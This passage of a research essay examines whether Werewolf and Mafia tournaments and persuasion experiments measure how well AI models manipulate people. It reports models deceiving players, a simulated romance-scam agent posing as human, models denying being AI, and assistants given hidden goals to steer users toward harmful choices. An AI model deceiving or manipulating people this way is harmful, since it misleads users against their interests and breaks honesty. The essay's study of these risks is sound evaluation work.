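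GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games (96.7%), but the published ratings imply a win rate of about 87% against these six opponents. GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest model, won 15%, while its rating implies 21%. The ratings understate the gap between the best and worst models, probably because Elo ratings change a little after each game and need many games to settle. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a tournament of ten models in 22 games, avoided this by fitting all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula but does not depend on the order of the games.

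Foaster also measured manipulation more directly, by counting how often the village voted out one of its own when a given model played the werewolves. On the first day, this happened in about 93% of GPT-5's games, 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 53% of Kimi K2's. Two werewolves and three or four villagers are normally left after the first night, so a random vote would hit a villager 60% to 67% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only GPT-5 clearly steered the vote. Villages facing the other models did about as well as chance or better, and against GPT-OSS-120B they voted out a villager only 14% of the time.

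None of this shows how GPT-5 compares with a person, because all the players were models. Adding human players would allow that comparison, but only if they played on both sides. If people played only as villagers, researchers could rank the models by how well they deceive people, but could not place human werewolves in that ranking. So human villages should face human werewolves in some games and each model's werewolves in others. If human werewolves won 40% of these games and a model's werewolves won 50%, the formula would put the model 70 points above people at deception. The precision of this comparison would depend on the number of human games, so it would again take hundreds.

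### Where a single rating breaks down

Researchers should report ratings by role, as they should win rates. In The Resistance, a game in which hidden spies sabotage missions, He and colleagues rated GPT-5-mini at 1,296 on the honest side, the highest of the ten models, but only 1,076 as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B was almost as good a spy, at 1,050, but had the lowest rating on the honest side, at 603.

Even separate ratings are misleading when a game has a third side. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins by being voted out. In 60 games between models, the Jester won 60–70% of the time and the werewolves never won more than 20%. When GPT-4.1 played the werewolves, they voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games. A werewolf who diverts suspicion onto the Jester keeps the village from finding the werewolves, but loses the game and would lose rating points.

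Alliances make players hard to rate in games without fixed teams, such as Diplomacy. He et al. rated players in such games by comparing each pair's final scores, as if every pair had played a duel. But if two players agree to attack a third, the third player's two "defeats" have a single cause, so they aren't independent results. A high rating can also make a player do worse, because the others may unite against the favourite.

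Elo also assumes that players can be put in a single order. Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If each pair plays equally often, all three win half their games and get the same rating. Now add eight more copies of B. A wins 66% of its games and C wins 34%, so A's rating will be far above C's, even though C still usually beats A. Several similar models from one company could distort a leaderboard in this way.

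Foaster saw signs of such "rock-paper-scissors" patterns in its results. However, each werewolf–villager pairing played only five games, and 4 wins out of 5 are compatible with a true win rate from 38% to 96%. If every pair produced a winner, three equally strong models would also form a cycle by luck one time in four. For its chess leaderboard, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches between every pair, which would make real cycles much easier to identify. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) questions whether a higher Elo rating means real progress across skills, and proposes analysing the competition as a game with equilibria instead.

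Published margins of error for ratings can also be too small. *MAUVE* (2021), a paper on machine-written text, notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes independent comparisons. He et al. counted one result for every pair of opponents in a team game, so if two spies beat three honest players, that single event counts as six results. They then estimated uncertainty by resampling these pairwise results rather than whole games. In a game like this, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 1 = 6, so the true margin of error would be √6, or about 2.4, times as wide. Resampling whole games would fix the problem.

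### Do people play in the newer arenas?

Most AI game leaderboards do not include human players. Kaggle's Game Arena, which Google DeepMind helped to launch, added Werewolf and two-player poker in February 2026. According to Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, models play all the games, while human experts such as the poker player Liv Boeree provide commentary. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf table at the time. The table gives an "Equilibrium Rating", which suggests that Kaggle is trying to avoid some of the problems with Elo.

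*MindGames* (2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games, including six-player Mafia. The competition rated the agents with TrueSkill, which gives each player an estimated skill and an uncertainty that shrinks with more games. In the final stage, 444 of the 882 Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move. An agent could therefore rise in the ranking because its opponents made errors, and the organisers warn that the Mafia ranking partly reflects this.

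*Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark of bluffing and bargaining, also uses TrueSkill. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating of 26.4 ± 4.9 had one of the widest margins of error because the model had played only 14 games. TrackerAgent, a program that is not a language model, beat six of the seven language models, so a high rating on this benchmark doesn't necessarily require skilful talk.

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an online collection of more than 57 text games, includes human players and ranks them all as a single competitor called "Humanity". This puts people and models on one scale, which the other arenas lack, but the human rating isn't a very reliable reference point. It combines beginners with experts and can change when different people visit the site. The rating's calculated uncertainty also shrinks with every game, even if the same few enthusiasts play most of them.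 Separate ratings for individuals, or for groups with known experience, would be more useful. *GameArena* (Hu et al., 2025) collected more than 2,000 sessions of people playing with models, so recruiting people on this scale is feasible, but those games test the models' reasoning rather than their ability to deceive.

### What to decide before the first game

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can make a chance result look convincing, often without realising it. To prevent this, they preregister the analysis by publishing a dated plan before the tournament, and they report any departures from it.

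The plan should name one primary outcome. If a model is no better than people and researchers test five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. For the invented tournament, whether each target votes against the deceiver is a closer measure of manipulation than who wins. *CaM-Wolf* reports a similar measure. The human player voted against the paper's agent in about 5% of games and against the simplest rival agent in 88%. These figures apparently combine games in which the agents were guilty with games in which they were innocent, so the plan should count only votes against actual deceivers.

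Exclusions need equally exact rules. The volunteers' win rate in *CaM-Wolf* can't be a simple count of 80 games, since 36 wins would be 45.0% and 37 would be 46.3%. The researchers may have left out or weighted some games. Either could be reasonable, but with a gap of 1.6 points, one or two games could reverse the order. In the invented tournament, the plan could exclude every game in which the server failed but keep every game in which a player made an illegal move, since excluding only the model's illegal moves would inflate its result.

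The stopping rule determines when the tournament ends. If researchers test the result after each fifth of the games and stop as soon as it is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. To avoid this, they can either play all 538 games of each kind before testing or use a stricter threshold at each check (about 1.6% for five checks). The plan that sets the stopping rule should also fix the model version and the prompt. *MindGames*, for example, froze all submissions before its final stage, reset the ratings, and required at least 50 Mafia games per agent.

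Researchers need a rule for handling abandoned games, which can leave the true win rate almost unknown, as happened with the public So Long Sucker games. One reasonable rule is to count a deceiver who leaves as having lost, and to replay the game if a target leaves before the first vote. If a target leaves later, the others could continue with an empty seat. The researchers should also report how the result would change if every abandoned game had gone the other way.

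Finally, the plan should state the smallest difference that matters, since this determines how many games are needed and what a null result means. Suppose the researchers chose 10 points, and the model wins 42% of its games while humans win 40% of theirs. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 points. The researchers can conclude that the model is probably not 10 points better than people, but not that the two are equally good. If a 5-point advantage would be worrying, for example because the model could talk to millions of people, they should have planned for 1,529 games of each kind, or about 2,140 with returning players.

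## What a result says about manipulation outside the game

Suppose a well-run tournament finds that a model misleads people more often than human players do in the same seat. It is tempting to conclude that the model would also be the more dangerous manipulator outside the game. That argument needs six premises:

1. The model misled people in the game more successfully than human players did.
2. It would keep this lead when the targets don't expect deceit.
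3. It would keep the lead when the targets have a lot to lose.
4. It would keep the lead over weeks of contact.
5. It would keep the lead with the kinds of people manipulators choose.
6. Somebody would use the model to manipulate people, or the model would do so on its own.

A tournament can establish only the first. Experiments in which models try to influence people outside a game provide some evidence on the others.

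### Players expect deceit

Mafia players have agreed to be lied to, so a tournament can't show that a model would be willing to wrong anyone. Players are also on their guard, which presumably makes them harder to fool, so both models and human liars should fool a larger share of people outside the game. The gap between the two could widen or vanish there. For example, if a model fools 40% of alert players and a person fools 30%, both might fool 80% of people who suspect nothing.

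Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested advisers whose targets knew about a conflict of interest. Participants chose between two virtual index funds with different fees. For the same investment, one fund paid less than the other whatever the market did, but this was hard to see. Some participants got no advice, while others chatted with another participant or with a bot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The adviser had to promote a randomly selected fund.

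Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that their adviser's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund triggered it. Some investors who talked to the bot received a similar warning about the bank that supposedly provided it. The table shows how often investors chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it.

| Adviser | Investors who chose the worse fund |
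|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| Another participant | 51.2% |
| Chatbot, with the warning about the bank | 64.8% |
| Chatbot, with no mention of a bank | 65.6% |

These figures include all three rates needed to compare a model with a person. The human advisers' effect was 14.9 percentage points and the bank chatbot's was 28.5, so the difference *D* is 13.6 points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 22). The warning made no clear difference to the chatbot's influence. But a warning that an adviser may be biased is much milder than knowing that another player wants to beat you, so the chatbot might still do worse against people who expect lies.

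The chatbot may also have understood the fees better than the human advisers did. In a separate check, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, while over a third of investors without advice chose the wrong one. Many of the human advisers were probably confused too, and an adviser who sincerely recommends the worse fund is not deceiving anyone. In a smaller, exploratory version with people who reported working as financial advisers, the gap narrowed but did not close.

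### The stakes are small

Losing a game of Mafia costs a player nothing, or at most a small bonus. People with their savings at stake may check what they hear, ask a relative or wait a day. But a manipulator can exploit the fear and hope that come with high stakes.

The fund experiment can't settle this. Given the fees and the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so investors had little reason to examine the advice closely.

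In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured donations of real money, though again the sums were small. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, usually for about ten minutes, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more.

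Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as AI being more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Taking the published confidence intervals together, the true ratio could be as low as 2 or as high as 11. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1). Canvassers normally speak to people, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. It is also unclear whether people would give £500 as readily as 20 pence.

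The donations show persuasion rather than manipulation. The model was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and someone who donates because of true facts has not been misled.

### Contact is short

A game lasts minutes or hours, whereas a romance scam can last months. A longer relationship gives the manipulator more time to build trust and the target more time to notice contradictions.

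*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) simulated the trust-building stage of such a scam. For a week, 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries. The agent added typing delays and small errors, kept notes on earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. All the chats were platonic.

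On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 10 participants (46%) and the human partners with 4 (18%). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the model (p = 0.007).

The paper calls the difference in compliance significant, but whether it is depends on how many people complied with both partners. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, then six people complied only with the model and none complied only with the human. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four ignored the model's request, the split would be seven to one, and the chance would be about 7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

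The requests also differed, with the human partners recommending a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some people may simply have found a productivity app more useful. Having both partners recommend each app to half of their participants would have removed this problem.

The human partners were also a weak stand-in for real scammers. They were recruited from a university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their normal work. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, so it may have gained trust by being more available and attentive rather than by choosing better words. That would still help a scammer, but it is a different skill from lying convincingly in a game where everyone gets the same time to talk.

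A week is also too short to show whether influence lasts. In three other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a political position before and after a chat of about 14 minutes, and contacted them again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and human persuaders had moved them by 7.3. By the follow-up, these effects had shrunk to 1.9 and 0.4 points. In the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

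### The targets are not vulnerable

Game players are volunteers, and researchers often exclude people who might be harmed. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 233 participants that excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Each participant imagined having a given problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. They rated four possible solutions, talked for at least ten turns with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, and then rated the solutions again.

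One of the four solutions was best for the user, and the other three were harmful in different ways. A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative assistant had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful solutions, and a third assistant had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the odds that participants rated the promoted solution above the best one, relative to the odds after talking to the neutral assistant.

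| Assistant | Financial choices | Emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 5.24 times | 5.52 times |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 7.96 times | 5.71 times |

Odds ratios look larger than the corresponding ratios of percentages. If 10% of people preferred the harmful solution after talking to the neutral assistant, odds 5.24 times as high would mean about 37%, not 52%, which would still be a large effect. The list of tactics did not clearly make the assistant more effective, so a hidden goal may be enough to make an assistant manipulative. But the trial had no human manipulators, and the participants had nothing to lose because the problems were imaginary.

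People who had worked in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that operators look for targets who are lonely, responsive and unsceptical, and quickly drop everyone else. The average success rate among healthy volunteers could therefore be far lower than the rate among the people a scammer would pick. A model's lead over human scammers wouldn't necessarily be larger with those people, since human scammers pick them too.

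There is some evidence that a model's lead extends across different kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by age, politics, personality and other characteristics, and AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups. However, all the participants had signed up for paid online surveys.

### Skill is not inclination

Results from Mafia show how well a model deceives when its role requires it. They are most relevant to misuse, where a scammer or propagandist would also tell the model to deceive. They provide little evidence about whether a model would manipulate its users on its own.

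Akbulut and colleagues tested how much instructions matter in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with the model or read information cards, and gave their view again. They could also act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. In one version, the researchers prompted the model to use manipulative techniques to promote one side. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive.

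In the policy studies, a model judge checked responses for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and false promises. It found them in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Even the lower figure doesn't measure the model's natural inclination to manipulate, because the model still had instructions to pursue a hidden goal. A better test would give the model an ordinary task in which manipulation happens to help, without mentioning influence.

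More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy studies, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. The manipulative prompt did better on one of four outcomes in finance and on changing people's minds in health, although the researchers had not counted manipulative techniques in those studies. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in agreement, while those in which it disparaged an outside group were more likely to. These correlations do not show causation, since the model may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting.

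The comparison with cards also does not show whether the model was better than a person, because no human persuader took part. The cards are an imperfect no-influence condition as well, because they favoured one side, like the model. The results varied widely between topics and countries. The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. If a model's influence differs this much between financial and health advice, a result from Diplomacy is a poor guide to its influence in either.

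### Why games can understate or overstate the danger

The biggest thing games leave out is scale. A model in a tournament is one player, but outside it could talk to thousands of people at once. Suppose a human scammer contacts 100 people a month and succeeds with 10. A model half as convincing would lose to the scammer in a tournament, but if it contacted 10,000 people a month, it would succeed with 500, which is 50 times as many.

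In one scam-compound division of about 300 people, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, mostly by text. All 34 insiders they asked about AI said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. Cost was still the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than a model. As models get cheaper, syndicates could adopt them even if they lie no better than the workers.

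Games also give the model little personal information. It has only a nickname and a chat log, whereas a real manipulator may know the target's job, politics and worries. It is uncertain how much such knowledge helps. Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found only small gains from personalisation.

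Other features of games make manipulation easier than in ordinary life. The aim is fixed and there are few possible moves. The targets can't easily leave, look things up or ask a friend. Outside a game, a manipulator first has to reach people and hold their attention. Even the direct experiments mostly skip this step by paying people to keep talking.

Models also have permission to lie in a game, and one that lies freely in Mafia may refuse to help with a scam. The models that Gressel and colleagues tested had only weak safeguards against deception outside a game. They instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as a person, then asked each model five direct questions about whether it was an AI, repeating each question 20 times. None of the models admitted to being an AI. Newer models may behave differently, so developers need to repeat the test with each release.

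Akbulut and colleagues criticise benchmarks set in games for leaving out the open-ended, high-stakes situations where manipulation does harm. This is a strong objection to games played only by models, because those games have no human targets. Games with human players at least measure an effect on people, even if the situation is artificial.

### Why people can win games and lose arguments

People won 88.4% of the completed public games of So Long Sucker, and human Diplomacy players persuaded others more often than Cicero did. Yet in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about another topic.

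| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second attempt, 43 of them spent about eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

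**The tasks are different.** The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

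Presenting many facts is less useful in a strategic game. A Diplomacy player who wants to know whether Germany will attack needs a reason to trust Germany, and facts about the map can't provide one, however many there are. Writing a lot may backfire, as it seemed to in the Mafia games of Eckhaus and colleagues. It also doesn't help a model keep track of the board.

In the political experiments, participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and the two were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A persuader would therefore lose little by inventing facts, at least in a short chat with someone who doesn't check them.

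**The listeners have different interests.** Someone discussing immigration policy loses nothing immediately by agreeing. A Diplomacy player who wrongly trusts a neighbour may lose two supply centres, so they have good reason to doubt even a strong argument. The fund experiment falls between these cases because the investor could lose money but was not competing with the adviser.

**Listeners may not know they are talking to a machine.** Diplomacy players knew that some of their opponents were bots, and So Long Sucker players knew that all of theirs were. Participants in the political and romance-scam experiments did not know. This could explain part of the contrast, but investors in the fund experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, and it still influenced them more than people did. Knowing that a rival is a machine may matter more than knowing that an adviser is one, because the other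 players can gang up on a rival.

**The models come from different generations.** Cicero dates from 2022, while the political experiments included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But age can't explain all of the difference in results, because the agent in the romance-scam study used older models than Gemini 3 Flash, which people beat easily at So Long Sucker. The differences in task and listener seem more important. However, no experiment has yet tested the same model and the same people in both a game and a persuasion task, which would show directly whether success in one predicts success in the other.

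### What a developer or regulator can infer

A loss to people is weak evidence that a model is safe, since poor tactics or a poor prompt could also have caused it. Even from a careful study, a developer could conclude only that the model was no better than those people at misleading others in that game and setup. The model might still cause harm across a million private conversations.

A win deserves more weight than a loss if the researchers measured deception separately from winning, because it shows that the model can mislead people who are on their guard. How much either result should change anyone's mind depends on how often dangerous and harmless models would each win. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model would be a dangerous manipulator, and that dangerous models win such tournaments 50% of the time, because tactics often decide the result, while harmless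 ones win 20% of the time. A win then raises the estimate to about 38%, while a loss lowers it only to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but a loss will always give weak reassurance if dangerous models often lose too.

Losses also go out of date faster than wins. If one model misleads people well, its successors probably can too, unless the developer trains them not to, but an old model's loss is weak evidence about a new model. The fund, political and donation experiments all finished by mid-May 2026, so even these results may understate what current models can do.

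Developers can sensibly use tournaments to decide what to test next. If a model wins, they could test it in an advice task like the fund experiment, with human advisers as the baseline, and separately test whether it manipulates people without being instructed to. The tests should cover the areas where people will use the model, because success in finance did not predict success in health. Google already includes results from Akbulut and colleagues' method in its model card and safety-framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding human persuaders would show whether the model increases the risk beyond what a person already poses.

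For a regulator, a tournament result is less relevant than an experiment in which people make worse choices for themselves, even if they lose only a few pence. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fooling a Mafia player causes no such harm, and winning the game doesn't show that harm is likely elsewhere.

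The fund experiment gives regulators little reason to think that disclosure would protect people. Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest did not make its chatbot noticeably less persuasive, and Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from Salvi and colleagues (2026) for chatbots that promote sponsored products. Limiting the length and speed of replies would address the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it would also make honest chatbots less useful. A rule against giving an adviser a hidden sales target would be more precise, because it would not restrict honest advice.
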